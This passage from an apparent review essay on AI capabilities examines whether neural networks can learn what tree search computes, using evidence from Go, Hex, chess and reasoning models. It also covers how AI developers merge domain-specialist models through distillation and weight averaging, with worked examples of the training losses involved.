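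They disagree, or would make different predictions, on five points:

1. **Can a network learn what a search computes?** Hassabis said in April 2026 that the leading general models were still poor at chess. Gemini would sometimes recognise a move as a blunder, fail to find a better one, and play it anyway. He thought one or two adjustments might fix this. If larger networks trained on a search's outputs closed the gap to the search even on the hardest new problems, that would favour the stepping-stone view. A gap that widened with difficulty, however large the network, would favour lasting scaffolds.

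2. **Can developers merge many specialists into one model without loss?** Hassabis's warning about regression contrasts with an earlier remark to Patel that training on code can improve a model's general reasoning. If a model's other abilities held steady or improved after training on a specialist's data, absorption would look more attractive. If they declined, and went on declining in larger models, it would make more sense to keep the specialist as a tool.

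3. **What caused the general model's gains?** Luong and Lockhart reported that they had trained Gemini on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of high-quality solutions, but they did not attribute either to AlphaProof. If a model trained without any specialist material did much worse, absorption would be the better explanation. If it did equally well, the specialist's date would be weaker evidence about the next domain.

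4. **Which domains hold out, and why?** Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Specialists have done well on such problems, but the same conditions help anyone who wants to train a general model. A general model that matched AlphaFold without calling it would count heavily against the persistent-tool view. A specialist's lasting lead would count in favour of that view only if developers had seriously tried to close the gap, or had good economic reasons not to.

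5. **Are the gains from scaffolds shrinking?** A fixed set of tasks would favour Brown almost automatically, because a model that already solves 95% of them leaves a scaffold little to add. A fairer test would choose new tasks for each generation, all equally hard for the bare model, and give every model the best scaffold available at the same cost. Brown's view implies that the gain should fall towards zero even on these tasks, while Rajasekaran's implies that it should persist.

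## Whether a network can learn what a search computes

Board games are the best place to test whether a network can learn what a search computes, because researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how well its network plays alone. A network trained on a search's output keeps much of the search's strength, but it usually plays worse than the newest and strongest search.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained on its own search

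The first versions of AlphaGo learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves instead and, as Google DeepMind (2017) put it, became "its own teacher". Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the method. A single network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's weights. The first output, p, is the policy, with a probability for every move. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats a loop:

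1. The network proposes moves through its policy p.
2. A tree search improves on the proposal. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line.
3. The program counts how many simulations went through each available move and turns the counts N_a into probabilities, π_a ∝ N_a^(1/τ), where τ sets how strongly the most-visited moves dominate. It draws its move from π, does the same for the other side, and plays on until the rules decide the winner, z = +1 or −1.
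4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network, so the search starts from better proposals.

At each position along a line, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with a high P gets visits early, but each visit shrinks its U, so after a while it needs a high Q to get more. The search can therefore end up favouring a move with a low P.

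The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is the usual distillation loss, with the search as teacher and the network as student. The third keeps the weights small so that the network does not memorise its games.

Suppose a position has three sensible moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A search of 800 simulations (half AlphaGo Zero's number) finds that the opponent has a strong reply to A, and it visits A 100 times, B 600 times and C 100 times. With τ = 1, the targets are each move's share of the visits: 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The policy part of the loss is then −(0.125 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3 + 0.125 log 0.1), which is about 1.25 with natural logarithms. It would fall to 0.74 if the network matched the targets. One update changes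 the network only slightly, but after millions of positions it gives moves like B a high probability before any search. A later search can then use its 800 simulations to look further ahead.

A few months earlier, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had published the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, under the name *expert iteration*. The network, which they called the apprentice, learns to imitate the tree search, which they called the expert. The network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. AlphaZero applies this loop to other two-player games, including chess.

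The loop gets new information from the rules of the game, so the network is doing more than copying itself. The search works out what follows from a move, and the final score shows who actually won.

### How strong the network is alone

Silver and colleagues compared programs by Elo rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055.

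The usual Elo formula gives the weaker player a 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) chance of winning at a gap of d points. At a gap of 2,130 points, that chance is about one in 200,000, although nobody could test such a figure by playing. The network had trained on 29 million games played with its own search and still learned only part of what the search could do.

AlphaGo Zero's network, rated 3,055 without looking ahead at all, came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 in the same comparison, with its full search running on 176 graphics processors. In about two years, a single network had nearly caught up with a complete search system, although the complete system of 2017 was rated 2,000 points higher.

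The size of AlphaGo Zero's gap partly reflects its design, since the network was meant to guide a search, not to play alone. But its training also suggests what is hard for a network to learn. A "ladder" in Go is a long forced sequence of captures that can run across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, because anyone can follow them one move at a time, but Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Whether a ladder works can depend on one distant stone, which makes it difficult to judge from the board's general appearance.

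### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search in Hex, a game with simple rules in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and played the snapshots against each other. The best were on a par with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

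All the networks trained with a search of 64 positions per move. For the test on the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the search from one position to 512 and recorded which combinations of training and search gave the same playing strength. Each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold reduction in search. This trade-off continued down to a single position, where the network plays without looking ahead.

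This surprised Jones, who had expected a given amount of computation to help more during play than during training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet. On a small board, positions have enough in common that this broader improvement takes a manageable amount of computation.

The training computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in the size of the Hex board. If that trend continued beyond the boards tested, going from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 would take 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relationship between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, so the smooth improvement is not unique to Hex, though the fifteen-for-ten rate may be.

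### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to teach a network directly what a search computes. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after a given move. The resulting program plays the legal move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

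The largest network, with 270 million parameters (weights), earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memory cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. The network must have learned something general about what Stockfish's search would find.

The network did not learn everything that its teacher, a Stockfish setting, computed by search. In a tournament among programs, the network scored 2299 and its teacher scored 2711. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and its teacher solved 99.8%. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach" and that it was unclear whether more scale would be enough.

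Larger networks did better. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling the size again added 40. That is 40 to 60 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining the remaining 412 points would take seven to ten more doublings, or a network 100 to 1,000 times larger. This is a crude extrapolation from three networks, and a network that size would probably also need more data.

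Adding layers helped less. In tests on small networks with equal numbers of parameters, performance levelled off at about 16 layers and was no better at 32. The number of layers matters because a network works through its layers one after another and then has to give an answer, whereas a search can continue for as long as a position requires.

The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves were all nearly certain to win, it could switch between plans and fail to win. The researchers used Stockfish to choose among such moves, so the best result includes a little search.

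Training the search into a network also did not reduce the computation needed to run it. The researchers called their models too slow to be practical and expected them to do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation. A general model can therefore use less computation by calling a chess engine than by absorbing it.

Stockfish stayed fixed in this experiment, and Ruoss and colleagues thought a network trained this way was unlikely to play much better than Stockfish itself. AlphaGo Zero's training loop doesn't have this limit, because each new network gives the search a better starting point. Without search, networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, scored up to 2418, which was higher than the transformers. Ruoss and colleagues warned against reading much into comparisons with other engines, whose inputs and training differed.

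### Search written out as text

A language model can write intermediate work before it answers, and each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* to compare two ways of adding search to the same model. Their model, MAV, had 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini, but was trained only on games. It could track the board, list legal moves and estimate the value of each.

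In *external search*, code outside the model ran an AlphaZero-style tree search, while MAV supplied the evaluations and worked out the position after each move. If MAV's output had an invalid format, the code avoided that branch by assigning it a value of minus infinity. MAV's chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations, so each further improvement took more simulations than the last.

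For *internal search*, the researchers used Stockfish's evaluations to build small trees of moves and replies, wrote the trees out as text, and trained MAV to produce such text. The model could then list a few candidate moves, expand each one, compare the outcomes and choose, all in a single response with no outside program. It built a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one position it first chose a move that did not win, but found the only winning move after following its top three moves one step further.

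MAV played better when it used more tokens on the search tree. The trees were small, with at most four moves per position and a depth of two in the reported tests. Training required large numbers of positions that an engine had already evaluated. MAV could not hold a conversation, so its rating doesn't measure how well a general model plays chess.

Ratings with and without search are available for several programs:

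| Program | Alone | With search | Gain | Search per move | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| MAV (chess) | 2,923 | 3,209 | 286 | 2,000 simulations | Schultz and colleagues |

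For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, "alone" means the network that evaluates positions, which played better than the one that proposes moves. The ratings come from three different pools of players, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. MAV has about 100 times as many parameters as AlphaZero's chess network and gained the least from search, despite searching more. Larger networks learning more of what a search computes could explain this, but so could the different opponents or the difficulty of gaining points near the top of the scale.

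A network can learn a search in two senses. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict the answer a search would give. Schultz and colleagues trained one to carry out the search internally, which removed the engineers' search code, though the user still pays for the tokens it generates.

### Checking and backtracking learned from outcomes

MAV learned to search from examples of searches. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 showed that such examples are not necessary. An early version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model and learned by RL, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

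For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method gave each answer an advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. It then made the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

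Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can teach it to check its work. Suppose chains of reasoning end correctly 60% of the time without a check and 80% of the time when the model happens to include one. Chains with a check will then be over-represented among the rewarded chains. Training makes every word in a rewarded chain more likely, including the words that begin a check. The model can learn in the same way to abandon a stalled approach and try another, as a tree search does when it leaves one branch for a better one.

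R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and the model increasingly went back over its steps and explored alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers, a very simple scaffold, raised the score to 86.7%, almost nine points above what the model had learned to do alone.

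RL developed these habits in a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The team thought this earlier training had enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and that RL could then reinforce the good ones.

DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaGo more closely, by guiding the model's writing with Monte Carlo tree search, but had given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the team's two reasons. The first was that the search had too many possibilities to consider, since a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, compared with about 30 legal moves in a chess position. The team limited how far the search could expand each point, but the model could then get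 stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning because the search could reach no better one nearby.

The other reason was that the search needed a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, and such a model was hard to train. In Go, the final score of each game corrects the network's evaluations. An unfinished mathematical argument has no such score, and a wrong approach can look promising at first. Without reliable evaluations, the search could not produce better training data, so the loop that had worked for AlphaGo Zero did not start.

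These obstacles apply to one design and may not be permanent. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into a language model's RL training by treating a passage of 256 tokens as a single move. A line of reasoning limited to 16,384 tokens then has at most 64 moves, fewer than many games of Go. Its developers tried passages of 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that longer ones made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

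### Ord's exchange rate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much RL it takes to replace thinking time in language models. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plotted the model's AIME score against the computation spent on RL, the other against *inference compute*, the computation spent on answering. In both charts, each tenfold increase in computation raised the score by a roughly constant amount, but the gain from RL was half as large. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL raised it only from 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% with RL alone would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

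Ord checked his rule against later models, and two comparisons fit it. From the start of o1's training to the end of o3's, the amount of RL training grew about 10,000-fold and the score on a version of AIME rose from 26% to 88%. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL training for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

The rule is far less favourable to training than the one Jones found. If training computation grows by a factor of x, Ord's rule says it replaces a factor of x^0.5 in inference. Jones's fifteen-for-ten rate works out at x^1.18. To replace a 100-fold increase in search, a Hex player would need about 50 times as much training, and a language model 10,000 times as much RL. (Ord himself cites Jones in support of a rate of 1,000-fold inference for 100-fold training, but Jones's figure implies 15², or 225.)

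Several differences between the two cases could explain this, including how much the model learns from each attempt. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, which Jones also used, the search provides a full set of target probabilities at every move, so a 200-move game gives 200 detailed corrections. A language model may write 10,000 tokens and receive only the feedback that its final answer was wrong. Ord estimated that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as ordinary next-token training.

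The range of problems a network must handle probably matters too. Jones trained each network for one small board on which perfect play was achievable. A reasoning model has to handle any problem that can be posed in text, and Jones says that training needs more compute relative to search as the range of cases widens.

Jones and Ord also measured different things. Jones counted all the computation that went into a network, including the extra computation needed to make it larger. Ord counted only the RL and left out the pre-training before it, which used far more computation. A tenfold increase in a small part of the total would probably achieve less than a tenfold increase in all of it.

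This last difference is why companies found RL worthwhile despite the poor rate. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. If it also cuts the cost of inference to a third, a company breaks even once its bill for running the model would otherwise have reached about 14% of the cost of pre-training. When RL already costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training cost by 5.5. To break even with the same saving, the company's bill for running the model would otherwise have to reach almost seven times its previous total training cost. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that the other leading companies were close. He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer thinking, which companies pay for every time the model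 is used.

His estimate depends mostly on one company's charts and a few benchmarks, and a better RL method would change the slope. It also leaves out some of what RL does. By his own analysis, most of the early benefit of RL came from enabling models to make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer, so the training made the extra thinking productive as well as replacing some of it.

### Long reasoning as training data

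Ord's rate applies to learning by trial and error. Once a model has found a good chain of reasoning, though, developers can train another model on every token of it, so the computationally intensive discovery happens only once. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes how DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 samples to train smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These models reasoned better than their ordinary instruction-following versions. DeepSeek also trained R1 partly on selected outputs of its own intermediate versions.

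This is close to expert iteration, with a long chain of thought replacing the tree search and a checker selecting the successes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token the student generates, which gives similarly detailed feedback.

The reply weakens Ord's conclusion without overturning it. Finding good chains still takes computation, and selecting them requires a reliable method. DeepSeek relied on simple rules to check mathematics and code, but found such rules hard to construct for writing and warned that a model used as the judge could be exploited. A student model that learns from long chains also tends to write long chains, so even though it has learned the teacher's method, each answer may use as many tokens as before. To reduce that number, developers have to train the model to reach the same conclusions in fewer steps, which is harder the more the conclusion depends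 on the steps.

### Limits of search inside a chain of thought

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extending a single chain, sampling many complete answers, and searching over unfinished ones. A model that searches in its own text by extending a single chain can recover from an early misconception only by revising itself, and everything it writes afterwards follows from text that contains the mistake. An external tree search can keep exploring a separate line of reasoning that never contained it.

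The outside methods fail in other ways. Hariri and colleagues point out that generating more candidates gives an imperfect checker more chances to accept a wrong one, so more computation can make results worse. Combining a long chain with a modest number of separate attempts may therefore work better than using all the computation on either.

Models can also explore badly. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested them in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and repeated itself less than models without reasoning training. But compared with people and o1, it tried more new combinations that failed and no more that worked, which suggests that it explored less effectively. The study used only one game. DeepSeek-R1 was an early reasoning model, and o1 did better in the same test, so newer training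 may well have reduced the problem.

DeepSeek found a milder, opposite fault in R1, which sometimes kept reasoning about simple questions long after it needed to. R1 did use more tokens on harder problems, unlike methods with a fixed number of samples or simulations.

### What training can pay for in advance

Some of what a search finds applies to many problems. A shape that is weak in one game of Go is usually weak in the next, and an approach that solves one kind of equation will solve others. Developers can amortize this part of the search by training a network on past searches, so that it can apply what it learned immediately to a new case. This part includes good first proposals and quick evaluations, which explain how one network plays grandmaster-level chess without calculating the opponent's replies.

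A network can also learn to carry out the search itself. MAV learned to do this from written-out search trees, and R1-Zero learned it using only feedback on whether its answers were right or wrong. This supports Noam Brown's expectation that hand-built scaffolds will disappear, at least for tasks that fit in one chain of thought. The search still requires computation, but the model now does it by generating tokens instead of relying on a scaffold to make repeated calls.

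The remaining computation is specific to each problem. Whether a particular ladder succeeds, or whether the ninth step of a new proof follows from the eighth, can depend on a detail that no earlier problem shared. To cover such cases in advance, training would have to include an enormous number that nobody will ever ask about, and Jones's sevenfold increase per board size suggests that this quickly becomes impractical. A search computes only what the given problem requires. Where a mistake would matter, each answer also has to be checked, since a network's confidence is no substitute for running the test or the proof checker.

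The line between these parts moves as networks improve. By 2017, AlphaGo Zero's network could do nearly everything that had required a search on 176 processors in 2015. The second step of the stepping-stone argument, that developers can train a specialist's ability into a general model, is therefore plausible for a fixed level of difficulty. It is much less plausible for the hardest problems that a search can solve at any given time, where a general model will have to run its own search or call a separate one.

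## Whether many specialists can be merged into one model

As a routine step in building language models, several AI companies now make copies of one base model, train each copy in a different domain, and then combine the copies into a single model. Hassabis had warned that a similar process, training many specialists' abilities into one general model, would damage what the general model could already do.

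The method lets separate teams improve separate copies of a model at the same time, which is useful because each domain needs its own prompts, rewards and software (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*). The developers then have to combine the results in one model.

### Specialists as authors of training data

*DeepSeek-V3.2* described DeepSeek's version of the method in December 2025. The company started from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and trained specialists from it in six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. An agentic task takes many steps and usually involves tools, such as a web browser. The work also covered writing and general question answering. DeepSeek trained each specialist with large-scale RL in its own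 domain.

The specialists then generated the training data for the final model by answering questions from their own domains, some with a long chain of reasoning and some directly. DeepSeek trained the final model only on the text of these answers, not on the specialists' token probabilities.

According to DeepSeek, models trained on this data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further RL effectively eliminated the difference. It gave no figures for either claim. The further RL ran for thousands of steps and combined reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences in a single stage. DeepSeek mixed the domains to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities that often occurs when a model is trained on one domain after another.

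The mixed stage makes it harder to tell where the final model's abilities came from, because the model both copied its teachers' answers and practised in every domain itself. Separating the two effects would require comparing it with a model that had the practice but not the teachers.

DeepSeek also built an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning data and allowed to write longer answers. To improve Speciale's mathematical proofs, the company added the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, its earlier model for mathematics. Speciale performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics.

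This is a documented case of a specialist's tasks and scoring method passing to another model, so it counts as absorption for proofs. But the receiving model was only partly a generalist, because it was trained only on reasoning.

### Learning from more than ten teachers

For its next model, DeepSeek kept the specialists but replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which one student learned from more than ten teachers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each teacher first learned from examples in its domain and then by RL. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, using different penalties for long answers, so that the student could learn both to answer quickly and to think at length.

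As the student writes, a teacher scores each token, and DeepSeek's training minimises

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei)

where π_θ is the student, π_Ei is teacher number i, and w_i is the weight that the developers give that teacher. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a single point in the text, if the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v), then

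D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the student and the teacher agree completely.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the three terms are:

- 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = −0.235
- 0.3 × log(0.3/0.15) = 0.208
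- 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) = 0.277

They add up to about 0.25 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The third token contributes the most because the student gives it four times the teacher's probability, even though the student would write it only one time in five. A training step raises the probability of the first token and lowers the probabilities of the other two.

DeepSeek minimises the *reverse* KL, which weights each token by the student's probability, whereas ordinary distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, which amounts to minimising the *forward* KL, D_KL(q ‖ p), where q is the teacher and p is the student. Suppose a teacher solves half of its quadratic equations by factoring and half with the formula, and the student always factors. The reverse KL at that choice is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the student gives the formula zero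 probability. Reverse KL therefore lets a student settle on one of the teacher's good methods, and mainly penalises it for writing things the teacher would almost never write.

The direction of the KL divergence may not matter much in practice. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same student model both ways and got an average score of 69.8 with reverse KL and 69.4 with forward KL.

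The student writes the text because the reverse KL is an average over what the student would write, so calculating it requires samples from the student. This also lets the student learn to recover from its mistakes. A student that trains only on its teacher's text never trains on the situations that its own mistakes create. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps, and from then on it is in what *REGEN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an "unfamiliar zone". When the student writes, the teacher also scores the tokens that follow a mistake.

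If the formula is taken literally, every teacher scores every token. The best possible student would then be a weighted geometric average of all the teachers, and the coding specialist's predictions about a geometry proof would dilute the mathematics specialist's. DeepSeek explains that the student learns from the expert relevant to the task. Other developers state explicitly that they send each prompt to only one teacher.

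DeepSeek trains V4 by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because estimates based on a single token are very noisy. The single-token method takes less computation. It looks only at the token the student wrote and rewards it by log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. This gives the right answer on average, but in the three-token example, a single sample would put the divergence at −0.47, 0.69 or 1.39 nats. The average is 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.76, and half of the samples have the wrong sign. DeepSeek wrote that this noise often makes training unstable.

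That takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer has over a billion teacher probabilities. DeepSeek therefore stores the output of the teacher's last layer at each position, which is much smaller, and reconstructs the probabilities from it during training.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a student model learns more from the full vocabulary than from the sampled token alone. After 50 training updates from the same starting point, the student had gained 1.8 points with the full vocabulary and 0.5 with only the sampled token. Using just the student's 16 most probable tokens worked as well as using the full vocabulary, so the benefit seems to come from scoring the main alternatives at each point.

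### Other companies that use the method

On-policy distillation from several teachers has spread quickly. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two other large Chinese models, among those that use it. *Motif 3* (2026) combined seven specialists this way. Its developers chose not to compare full vocabularies, though their software could have done so. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and another recent model, Step 3.5 Flash, instead learned from text that their specialists had written, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

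Shanghai AI Laboratory merged some specialists into one model and kept another separate. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes using on-policy distillation to combine reasoning and agentic experts into one model with 397 billion parameters. For biology, the team left that model unchanged and attached a separate 4-billion-parameter module. At each token, a small router sets the weight of the module's prediction. The module raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32. The team kept it separate because retraining the main model for every new field might have damaged its general abilities.

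### How much of the specialists' gain survives

Most tests of merging report a *recovery rate*, the share of the specialists' improvement that the merged model keeps:

recovery = (merged score − base score) / (specialist score − base score)

At 100%, the merged model is on average as good as each specialist in that specialist's own domain.

The cheapest way to combine specialists involves no training at all. Developers subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's weights to find what its training changed, and then add the changes to the base:

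θ_merged = θ_0 + Σ_d c_d (θ_d − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the base model's weights, θ_d is the weights of specialist d, and c_d sets how much of the change to add. Once the developers have chosen the values of c_d, a computer can merge the models in minutes without a graphics processor.

Xie and colleagues compared adding up specialists' weight changes with several kinds of distillation. They used RL to train three specialists at a time from a shared small base model. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and an agentic task, and the other covered three agentic tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the largest of their four base models, adding up the weight changes recovered about 99% of the specialists' gain in both sets. Distillation recovered about 97%, whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. When the student wrote it, training took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as training on the teachers'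 successful answers. Adding weight changes worked less well in smaller models and when the specialists' domains overlapped.

The same study also trained a single model with RL on all three domains together, without specialist teachers, a comparison missing from DeepSeek-V3.2. This model recovered 102% of the gain in one set and 100% in the other, so separate specialists were not necessary in this experiment. The ability to merge specialists therefore does not show that the general model needed them. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance that mixed RL often causes, and that may well be true with ten or more domains.

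Merging looked much less reliable when Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Branch and Consolidate* on specialists that had moved further from their base model. The six specialists, built at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, had gone through large-scale training on examples as well as RL. Three ways of combining weights recovered between 24% and 42% of the specialists' gain. Ordinary on-policy distillation recovered 30%, and on agentic business tasks it left the student model worse than before distillation.

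The weights partly explain this. Liang and colleagues moved gradually from the base model's weights to each specialist's and measured performance along the way. Most of the improvement in business understanding appeared early. Performance on general reasoning and agentic tasks improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. An equal average of the base and six specialists contains only a seventh of each specialist's change, so it mostly preserves abilities that improve early, such as business understanding.

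The team raised recovery to 97% with several changes to the procedure. They started from the average of all the models' weights and used only prompts that a specialist answered better than the student. They gave every teacher the same influence, however long its answers were. They added a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far. Without it, the main stage of training recovered 61% instead of 91%. A short second stage then focused on general reasoning, which had lagged behind.

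These percentages can make the differences look larger than they are, because the specialists scored only 3.6 points above the base model on average. The full procedure beat ordinary distillation by 2.4 points.

*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had already found that on-policy distillation could fail to recover some abilities when the teachers had different kinds of training. Its method kept adding more of a specialist's weight change during distillation wherever the student lagged. This recovered 80% in the Kuaishou test, more than any other earlier method.

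Chang and colleagues studied an intermediate case, with five specialists in image tasks that had been trained in different ways from one base model. Adding a fifth of each specialist's weight change to the base model's weights closed 74% of the gap between the base and the best specialist in each domain. Fifty updates of distillation then raised this to 92%. In tasks about physical space, the merged model outscored the specialist, 57.1 to 56.0, because it had kept useful abilities from the other four.

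| Tested by | How the specialists were trained | Combining weights only | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Best merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | RL | 99% | about 97% | 99% |
| Chang and colleagues | Examples and RL, by different routes | 74% | 66% | 92% |
| Liang and colleagues | Large-scale examples, then RL | 24–42% | 30% | 97% |

The three tests used different models and benchmarks, so only large differences between their results are informative. Still, simple methods recover less of the specialists' performance as the specialists' training becomes more extensive and varied, and more careful distillation recovers most of what is lost. RL alone may change a model very little. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that RL moved each weight by about one step of the 16-bit number format in which developers release models.

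Yang and colleagues also found a more precise way to merge without training. Adding up weight changes applies the coding specialist's changes even to text about mathematics. Their method instead looks for weights W that reproduce each specialist's behaviour on the inputs that specialist actually receives. For one layer of the network, it minimises

Σ_d E‖Wx − W_d x‖²

where W_d holds specialist d's weights and x is an input to the layer from the specialist's own answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so a computer can solve it directly, layer by layer. If two specialists use completely different inputs, the merged layer can reproduce both exactly. If their inputs have the same statistics, the best it can do is average them.

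The researchers merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Olmo 3 7B. Over seven benchmarks the merged model averaged 61.1%, against 59.8% for the mathematics specialist, 53.6% for the coding specialist and 31.6% for the base model. Choosing the better specialist for each benchmark would have given an average of 62.8%, so the merged model recovered about 94% of the available gain over the base. On AIME 2025, one of the hardest tests, the method did no better than simple addition until the researchers removed a few answers in which the mathematics specialist had got stuck repeating itself. Those answers were so long that they made up a large share of all its tokens.

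### What an expert learns that a prompt can replace

A different method suggests why merging can be so easy. A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of vectors that developers insert before the user's question. The model processes these vectors like words, but they need not correspond to real words. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the base model answer like a specialist, without changing the model's weights. In 22 of 23 tests on mathematics, programming and agentic tasks, the prompt recovered at least 90% of what RL had added.

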